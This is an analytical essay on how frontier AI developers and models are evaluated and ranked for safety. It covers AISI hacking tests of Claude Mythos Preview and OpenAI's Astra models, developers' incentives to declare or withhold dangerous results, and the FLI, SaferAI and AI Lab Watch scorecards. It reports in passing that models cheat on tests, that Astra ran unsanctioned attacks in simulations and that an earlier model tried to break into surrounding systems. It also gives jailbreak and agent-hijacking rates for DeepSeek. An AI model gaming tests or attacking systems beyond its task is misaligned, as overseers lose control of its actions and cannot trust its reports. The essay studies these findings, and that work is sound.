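These rates depend on the test's settings as well as the models. AISI's February estimate capped each model at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In a later post, AISI showed that raising such caps changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve. Models can also distort a time horizon by cheating.

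General capability measures can also be used to measure danger. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the model's trajectory on a broad capability index in the chapter on dangerous autonomy, though the same trajectory could also have been used to promote the model in a launch post.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It claimed the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), some of them decades old. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic promised not to release the model to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which let selected technology companies use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software.

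AISI tested the model within days and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

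The simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

The press drew different conclusions from this test. Computing's headline called the attack capability "unprecedented", while Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, described Mythos as "much-hyped" and thought it was still unclear how serious the threat was. Both views were defensible, because AISI had found a large improvement over earlier models but had not found that Mythos could break into a typical bank.

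Three weeks later AISI published results from the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its warnings started to look like a ranking. Digital Watch ran the headline *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The South Korean outlet Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4% on the hardest challenges, ahead of Mythos with 68.6%. AISI's own post gave 73% for Mythos, perhaps because the set of challenges was slightly different. The gap between the two Mythos figures is larger than GPT-5.5's reported lead of 2.8 points.

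AISI itself describes GPT-5.5 as "one of the strongest models" it has tested, and reported in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 "trails" the leading American ones. In another post, AISI used its hacking tests to estimate how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best closed ones. A government that wants to know which models are dangerous has good reason to compare them, but "trails" describes the less dangerous model as a competitor that is losing.

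### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's safety framework has two upper levels of danger, High and Critical. In January 2026 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI would soon reach High in cybersecurity. CISO Marketplace (2026) reports that he announced this along with "exciting launches" for Codex, its programming product. When the first High model came out in February, some readers missed the warning. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* treated the level of danger as a mark of quality in cyber defence.

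A model reaches Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

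OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September, that Astra was its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known browser flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did far better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in doing so. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

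OpenAI presented this strong evidence of danger partly as good news. In its post, it called Astra more capable and more efficient than its predecessor. The published results are for Astra with access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security users that OpenAI planned to expand. A security company reading the warning would therefore also learn what it could do with Astra if OpenAI gave it access.

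### The Zero Energy test

The question of whether a dangerous result counts for or against a developer reached front pages with AISI's results of 1 December 2026. AISI's new simulation, Zero Energy, copies the network of a company that does sensitive research. It is much better protected than the earlier simulations, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. They spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

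| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thought the models could probably do more than they had shown. But some features of the test made it easier than a real attack, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of them. The models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and an important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a setup error let the models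 reach internal systems from the start. They still had no passwords, but they did not have to break in from outside.

Several outlets chose a more dramatic number over these details. Engadget's headline gives the time as five hours, and the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, adds a price of $50. Both figures come from the fastest of twelve runs, which took about a third of the median time and cost less than a third of the median amount. The fastest run may be the right one for a defender to worry about, but the outlets didn't make that argument in their headlines.

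AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy and plans to test other companies' models. The results show a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors, but can't show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google. OpenAI still got worldwide headlines about its model having "cracked" a test run by an institute with no commercial interest in the result.

### The charge of marketing

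Critics suspect that these announcements are advertising. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release tells investors and ministers that it leads the field. Few outsiders can try the model, and the developer chooses which of its capabilities to describe. The announcement can also resemble a product launch. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI gave its first warning about Astra to a news outlet.

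The charge can mean that the danger is exaggerated, or that it is real and the developer profits from saying so. Outside evidence can settle only whether the danger is exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had shown the two models level, partly because they used a weaker early version of Mythos and partly because several of the tests were nearly saturated.

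These benchmarks mostly measure skill at exploiting known flaws. The evidence that Mythos is much better at finding new ones is weaker. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In the browser Firefox, it found 271 flaws, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model. However, Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that nobody disclosed how severe the 271 were.

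Epoch AI fairly concludes that the Mythos models' abilities aren't just hype. The claim about exploiting flaws has held up well. The claim about finding them was plausible, but it was harder to separate the models' ability from the effect of the money Anthropic spent on the search.

Independent testing has given less support to OpenAI's claims about Astra's behaviour. In *Path to Astra*, the company called Astra "our most aligned model to date" and described a trap based on July's attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of those tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The two tests differ, so both results may be accurate. But outsiders confirmed the frightening claim about Astra and cast doubt on the reassuring one. One would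 expect the reverse if OpenAI had invented a danger to attract attention.

Defenders of the companies also point to what the companies lose by restricting a product. Anthropic gave up public sales of its best model, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, a warning companies don't usually give customers about a new product.

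These losses are real, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. A developer would lose little by withholding an unremarkable model, and doing so could make the model look formidable unless someone outside can test it. The losses can also be short-lived. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release 25 days after its first warning, and the Hugging Face attack caused part of that delay. A restricted release can even become a product. Within days of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted experts.

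Government intervention is perhaps a better answer to the charge, since a company that only wanted publicity would be unwise to frighten its regulators. After Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It thought the newest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some British company networks on their own. The day before AISI published its results, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda in 2027. Declaring a danger can also create legal trouble, as OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex did when it became the basis of the allegation that the company had broken California's law. But leading developers sometimes welcome tougher rules, as OpenAI did in California. Government attention shows that officials take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence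 of the developer's motives.

### Reasons not to declare a danger

Some safety frameworks give a developer a reason not to declare that its model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's policy until February 2026 required stronger safeguards at each higher level, and the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund report in their commentary for GovAI that Anthropic gave the resulting incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could bring very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it, and the public could have got a misleading picture of the risk.

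A developer can act on that incentive in several ways without lying. It can stop a test before the model's performance levels off. AISI found that Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A developer can also interpret a vague threshold strictly. OpenAI's definition of Critical, for instance, doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened".

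Williams and Freund point to a related problem with an exception in the old policy, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level without equivalent ones. If Anthropic wanted to use the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own model added little to the existing danger, even if the model added a lot.

None of this shows that Anthropic hid a result. It had introduced its third level of protections under the old policy, which took considerable effort. Its admission also helped its case for dropping the commitment to pause, so it isn't neutral evidence. But the same reasoning holds for any developer with a similar policy.

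The new policy has no cyber threshold, and the old one only listed cyber operations as something to assess. So when Anthropic announced six weeks later that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking, this didn't by itself trigger any safeguard in the policy. Anthropic chose the restrictions and could design them to suit its partners as well as the public. OpenAI had less discretion because its own framework required stronger safeguards for Astra once the company declared the Critical level.

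### Which incentive should dominate

A purely self-interested developer would declare a dangerous result if:

S + p × F > C

A developer acting only in its own interest would declare a dangerous result when *S* + *pF* > *C*. Here *S* is the value of the standing and sales it expects from the declaration, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards, delay and legal exposure that follow. *F* is what it would lose if outsiders found out that it had kept the danger quiet, and *p* is the chance that they would. Real developers also employ people who want to prevent disasters, which makes a declaration more likely than this rule suggests.

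For hacking, *S* is large because defenders will pay for the same skill that attackers want, and a developer can sell it to approved customers. *C* is modest if the company writes its own restrictions. Mythos fits this closely. *C* was higher for OpenAI's declaration about Astra, but *F* was unusually high so soon after Hugging Face, and AISI was likely to test the model anyway.

Developers are probably more likely to stay silent about a model's knowledge when it is useful for biological weapons. A drug company may value a model's skill in biology, but few legitimate customers will pay extra for help with the most dangerous steps, and strict safeguards can annoy ordinary scientists. A developer can advertise general skill in biology without declaring that its model has crossed the weapons threshold. A developer that has already built the safeguards is an exception, because it has little to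 lose by declaring this.

Automated AI research is harder to predict. Investors would be delighted by a model that could speed up its own developer's progress, so *S* may be larger than for any other danger. Anthropic's old policy set a high *C* by requiring a detailed case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy sets a higher threshold, but once a model reaches it, the company is expected to pursue goals from its own safety roadmap, so *C* is lower.

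Outside testing matters most where *S* is small, because a developer that expects no praise will declare a danger only if the law requires it, its staff insist or someone else is likely to find it. AISI can raise *p* for models it gets to test, but it can do little about a model that a developer uses only internally and never shows to outside testers.

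## Scorecards that grade whole companies

Even a thorough test of a model reveals little about how its developer makes decisions or treats employees who raise concerns. Scorecards cover these matters by grading a company's overall safety practice. The broadest is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes twice a year. The summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" among the index's aims. Like Duan, FLI is counting on reactivity, but it grades companies rather than models.

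### How FLI grades a company

The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies. FLI chose them partly by their rank on the Arena leaderboard. It also considered whether a company was still investing in advanced models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. A measure of capability therefore partly determines which companies get a safety grade, which makes sense if the most capable models are the most dangerous. But it also means that a careful small developer can't gain standing from the index, and that a reckless developer can avoid a bad grade if its model is mediocre. FLI makes some exceptions, such as keeping DeepSeek even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time.

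FLI's staff then collect evidence on 37 indicators, using system cards, company policies, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. They group the indicators into six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release;
- current harms (9), such as results on HELM Safety and other benchmarks, known incidents and military use;
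- safety frameworks (4), on how a company's published policy deals with risk;
- existential safety (4), such as a strategy for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities;
- governance and accountability (4), such as company structure and protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing (10), such as publishing the standing instructions given to a model and taking part in voluntary agreements.

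Data collection for this edition ended on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect its models' attack on Hugging Face the following month.

Seven reviewers read the evidence. Six are academics, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer gives every company one letter grade, from A+ to F, in each domain that fits their expertise. FLI describes what each grade requires, so in principle every company could get an A. It sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may base a governance grade mostly on whistleblowing and another mostly on who controls the board.

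FLI converts the letters to points on the American university scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F. It averages the reviewers' points in each domain and then averages the six results:

Overall score = (sum of the six domain averages) / 6

FLI keeps each panelist's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that the whole panel thought a company was mediocre or that the panel was split between high and low grades.

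Every domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. This choice of weights affects companies' overall grades. Anthropic has a D+ for existential safety, a domain that the Future of Life Institute admits leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, and its overall grade would rise from C+ to B-.

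The index gives a company credit in risk assessment for testing whether its model is dangerous, whatever the result. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, met the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Its risk assessment grade still rose from D to D+. To that extent, the index weakens the incentive to withhold evidence that a model is dangerous.

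### The grades since 2024

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) graded six companies on 42 indicators. The second edition, in July 2025, added DeepSeek. That year's winter edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), added Alibaba Cloud, and the latest edition added Mistral.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
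| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | n/a | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | n/a | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | n/a | n/a | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI has gained the most since 2024, almost a full point, and Meta has doubled its score. Most of the improvement came before December 2025. Over the next six months, Meta's score rose, while those of the other seven companies in both editions fell. Meta had published a fuller account of how its models could cause harm, and it answered FLI's survey, which it had ignored in the winter.

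Small changes in score between editions mean little because FLI changed the test. Two reviewers left and one joined between the last two editions, and FLI added the indicators on incidents and military use. Anthropic's loss of 0.01, or even Google DeepMind's of 0.07, could easily come from these changes. xAI's loss of 0.52 is harder to explain that way. FLI's reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children, and found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

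Anthropic had the best score in every domain in the winter and in five of the six by the summer. OpenAI overtook it in the sixth, risk assessment, although both have a C+ there. The highest grade in any domain is Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. In existential safety, the highest grade is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share, and six of the nine companies failed.

### Fifth place by a hundredth of a point

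Z.ai ranks fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. Converting the published domain letter grades back into points and averaging them reverses the order of the two companies.

| Domain | Z.ai | Points | Alibaba Cloud | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | 0 | F | 0 |
| Current harms | C- | 1.7 | C- | 1.7 |
| Safety frameworks | D- | 0.7 | D- | 0.7 |
| Existential safety | F | 0 | F | 0 |
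| Governance and accountability | F | 0 | D- | 0.7 |
| Information sharing | D | 1.0 | D | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.57 | | 0.68 |

FLI rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because B- begins at 2.7. A letter doesn't show where in its range a company scored. This loses the most detail for an F, which covers everything from zero to just under 0.7, while other letters cover 0.3 or 0.4.

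Alibaba has a higher letter grade than Z.ai only in governance, a D- against an F. Their real governance scores could be 0.70 and 0.69, but the conversion treats them as 0.7 and zero. Z.ai also has three Fs to Alibaba's two, so it can have more points that the conversion leaves out. Z.ai's average of 0.88 requires a total of about 5.28 across the six domains, but its letters convert to only 3.4. More than half of the missing 1.88 points must come from the domains it failed. Based on the letters alone, Z.ai could average anywhere from 0.57 to 1.07 and Alibaba from 0.68 to 1.12, so the letters are consistent with either order.

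FLI's order is arithmetically correct, but Z.ai's lead is too small to matter, since fifth place may depend on one reviewer's grade in one domain. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one changed a D- to an F, the company's overall score would fall by 0.7 / (7 × 6), or about 0.017, which is more than Z.ai's lead. With three reviewers, the minimum FLI set for the winter edition, it would fall by about 0.039.

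The other gaps are larger, and the same conversion leaves every other company in its place. How large a gap must be before a reader can trust it depends on how much the reviewers disagree, which FLI doesn't publish. Suppose five reviewers graded each domain and their grades typically lay 0.7 points from the average. If their errors were independent, the difference between two companies' overall scores would have a standard error of about 0.18. Google DeepMind's 0.69-point lead over Meta would then be convincing, but OpenAI's 0.27-point lead over Google DeepMind would be doubtful. The true error may be smaller, because a harsh reviewer lowers both companies' grades.

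Letter grades can also be misleading about changes over time. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the last two editions, and its grade dropped from C+ to C because the score crossed the 2.3 cutoff. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but its grade stayed at C.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only the text of companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI's staff scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% for a practice it never mentions, 25% for one it partly addresses, and 100% for one it addresses in an exemplary way, and it scores lower for writing "we may consider"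 than for writing "we will".

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the people who make the decisions. Within each group, SaferAI gives more weight to what it considers more important. In the version of these weights in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), covering the risks known from the literature counted for half of a category, that category for 40% of its group, and the group for a quarter of the total. That criterion was therefore worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5% of a company's score.

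SaferAI also published a reason for each of its 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks. A critic can find the exact judgement that seems wrong and calculate how much it affects the overall score, which nobody outside FLI can do with the AI Safety Index.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The Emirati company G42 was third with 24%, ahead of Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which is a conflict of interest, though the published reasons make favouritism easier to detect.

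The scores are low partly because SaferAI compares a young industry with ones that have managed risk for decades. As a more realistic target, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. A developer could therefore improve its score a great deal by copying its competitors, and the same is true of the model reports that Reed and colleagues assessed.

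SaferAI has changed its method before. Its original system, described in *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, graded companies out of 5 and covered all their public documents, which Stelling and colleagues thought could favour large companies that publish a lot. FLI reports that SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The 34% in the paper is for a version of its policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

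### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is one person's scorecard. Stein-Perlman (2025), who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, lists actions companies could take to improve safety and scores seven companies on them. The actions are grouped into categories, with a weight for each action within its category and for each category in the total. In July 2025, Google DeepMind scored highest on planning for the sudden arrival of dangerous capabilities, with 26%, while Anthropic scored 14% and OpenAI scored zero. Anthropic scored highest on sharing information about risks, with 35%, while Google DeepMind scored 13%.

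Stein-Perlman has doubts about these percentages. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the current version, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean, he replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. That was a fair answer then, but a scorecard that depends on one volunteer's time can quickly go out of date. FLI lists the site's last update as 15 September 2025, and the leading companies have since replaced their models and rewritten several of their policies.

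### How the scorecards agree and differ

The scorecards share some material. FLI takes the structure of its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also gave it evidence. Part of FLI's list of published safety research comes from AI Lab Watch. When FLI and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first, their results are not fully independent, although FLI's reviewers decide its grades themselves.

Company scorecards can reach different conclusions from the same documents. SaferAI placed Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". FLI's reviewers, using SaferAI's indicators the same winter, gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%, but it also counted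 safety research and other practices. Meta could truthfully cite SaferAI's scorecard to claim it was ahead of Google DeepMind, even though it was far behind on the other two. Company scorecards therefore leave some of the same room for selective claims as safety benchmarks do.

### Reliance on what companies disclose

Anyone who grades a company from outside has to use what the company reveals. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It surveys companies to fill gaps in the public record, but the companies write the answers. News reports and outside benchmarks are a better check because the companies don't control them.

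This reliance produces some odd results. Alibaba Cloud has a higher governance grade than Z.ai, even though reviewers cited retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba Cloud and mentioned no known case at Z.ai. Some reviewers found too little at Z.ai to evaluate. Openness can also count against a company. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own internal use of a model, and reviewers then criticised it because some testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Other companies may do the same or worse without outsiders knowing.

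Chinese companies are also difficult to grade because their government imposes binding rules on matters that American companies often address through voluntary promises. FLI gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese law in each domain and lets them decide how much credit it deserves. This is fairer than ignoring the law, but the decision is hard because a company can obey the law without taking the lead on safety.

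The criticism applies to transparency scores in general. EleutherAI, a research group, objected that Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gave GPT-4 half the available points for methods and basic description, even though OpenAI had revealed nothing significant about how it built the model.

FLI's approach is much easier to defend if people read the grades as a measure of accountability rather than an estimate of how dangerous a company's models are. A company that wants the public's trust should provide evidence, and one that provides none has earned a low grade. But eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns buyers that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

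### The reviewers' leanings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has strong views on AI. Its 2023 open letter called for a pause on training large models, as TIME noted when it covered the scorecard's first edition. Some of its reviewers are also outspoken. On FLI's page for the Summer 2026 edition, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, calls the industry's lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Companies can also get credit for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

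FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and in 2024 it favoured academics over people from industry to avoid such conflicts. This addresses reviewers' financial interests but not their opinions. FLI accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgement and that no panel can cover every field.

Strict reviewers would lower every company's grade without changing the order. More seriously, reviewers who fear a catastrophe may favour companies that talk about one. This bias would probably affect grades for existential safety most. Without that domain, the top four companies would stay in the same order, and Mistral, which reviewers faulted for dismissing existential risks, would still fail and come last. Reviewers have also criticised Anthropic harshly, even though it shares many of their worries. One thought that its retreat from a promise to pause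 had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

These points suggest that the reviewers' leanings affect the level of the grades more than the ranking. FLI could make this easier to test by publishing each reviewer's grades for each domain anonymously. It could also let readers apply their own judgement. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, an October 2023 assessment by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, let readers change the scores and see the effect on the totals.

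### Paperwork and practice

Several of FLI's indicators give companies credit for signing the European Union's code of practice, filing a report with the G7 group of countries or answering FLI's own survey. These acts are easy to verify, but none of them makes a model safer by itself. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in SaferAI's ratings, which reward a commitment even if the company carries it out badly or not at all. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

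FLI keeps practice and promises in separate domains as far as it can. Its current harms domain covers outcomes, and its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have run. Reviewers can also mark a company down when its conduct contradicts its policy. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but lowered its governance grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent. This works when a journalist or former employee has exposed the conduct. A buyer who mainly cares how a company's products behave can ignore the overall grade and look at the grade for current harms.

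The overall grade combines the separate grades, so a good safety result has little effect on it. If OpenAI made its models so much safer and handled incidents so well that reviewers raised its grade for current harms from C to A, its overall score would rise by at most a third of a point, to 2.61, still behind Anthropic's. It could gain as much by raising its grades for safety framework and governance by one letter each, and much of that work would be rewriting documents.

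## Standards bodies, governments and auditors

Scorecards such as FLI's and SaferAI's depend on public evidence. Auditors and government testers can examine unreleased models and internal records if the developer agrees or the law gives them the right. Some of these bodies can also issue a certificate or other recognised mark based on a test, which people accept without studying the test itself.

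### Rankings and certificates

A certificate shows that a developer meets a minimum standard but, unlike a ranking, doesn't show which developers are best. Suppose there are ten developers, one at each safety level from 1 to 10, and buyers know this but can't tell which developer is at which level. They would expect a level of 5.5 from any of them. If a certifier then approves every developer at level 4 or above, buyers would expect an average of 7 from the seven with a certificate and 2 from the three without. Having the certificate would therefore raise buyers' expectations of a developer by 1.5 points, while lacking it would lower them by 3.5.

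The developer at level 10 gets no more credit from a certificate than the one at level 4, so it would prefer a ranking. The developer at level 3 has the most to gain from improving. If it rises one level and gets the certificate, buyers' expectations of it jump from 2 to about 6.6. In the terms scholars use for organisations, a certificate mostly gives legitimacy, and a ranking gives reputation. Certificates can therefore push the worst developers to improve, but a race to the top requires rewarding the best ones.

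If a certifier set the minimum at level 9, only two developers would hold its certificate, which would then work almost like a ranking. The other eight would have good reason to oppose that minimum, and developers often sit on the bodies that set it. Grades such as AILuminate's are a compromise, since most developers could realistically earn a higher grade.

### Industry consortia

MLCommons announced its AI safety working group in October 2023 and released the first full version of AILuminate fourteen months later, which is fast for a shared standard. The group was open to outsiders, but the consortium's member companies pay for much of its work, and they include developers whose models MLCommons grades. Their involvement makes the industry more likely to accept the results, but it also helps explain why MLCommons let some providers keep their systems off the published list.

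Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the members fund it. The Forum publishes guidance on testing but doesn't grade models. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, for instance, recommends testing a model under both ordinary use and deliberate attack, because each kind of test misses risks that the other finds.

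The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that third parties can confirm a developer's safety claims and add independence, but only in "appropriate contexts". A developer could accept this position and still decide that outside testing isn't appropriate for its next model. Texts that rival companies must all accept tend to contain vague phrases like this. The forum could still set a useful minimum, because it is hard for one member to quietly drop a practice that all the members follow.

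### Formal standards

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. A company that follows it must assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks and effects of its systems, check its own work and correct any problems it finds. The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful answers or any other score a model must meet.

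Experts nominated by national standards bodies draft an international standard, and the national bodies then vote on it. To pass, it needs the support of two-thirds of the national bodies taking part in the work, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The process usually takes about three years. That is too slow for benchmarks, because the best models can saturate a new test within a year or two. Management standards stay useful for longer, which is one reason formal bodies prefer them.

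A company that wants the certificate pays an accredited certification firm for an audit, then has a smaller check every year. The certificate is public, but the audit report usually isn't. Schellman, an American audit firm, certified Anthropic in January 2025. Amazon and Google had obtained certificates for some of their AI services a few weeks earlier, and Microsoft followed soon after. The certificate may reassure a purchasing department, but it can't show which company is safest when several leading ones obtain it within a few months.

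CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards to accompany the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Once the European Commission formally accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission asked for the first standards by April 2025, but the two bodies missed that deadline. The standards mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, so they don't settle how to test a general-purpose model.

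Companies can afford to send staff to years of technical meetings, while charities and academics often can't. The AI Act therefore creates an Advisory Forum with seats for civil society, business and the standards bodies. In April, ECNL (2026), a group that defends civil society organisations, published an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complained that the Commission had named no Forum members seven months after applications closed.

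### Government institutes

Governments can set up testing bodies much faster than they can agree on standards. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both date from November 2023. Taxpayers fund both bodies, but they rely on developers for early access to closed models, which companies mostly give by agreement. The two bodies choose which of their results to publish. AISI, for example, published its results on Claude Mythos Preview.

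Governments are less obviously neutral when they compare companies from rival countries. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that used 19 benchmarks to compare three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

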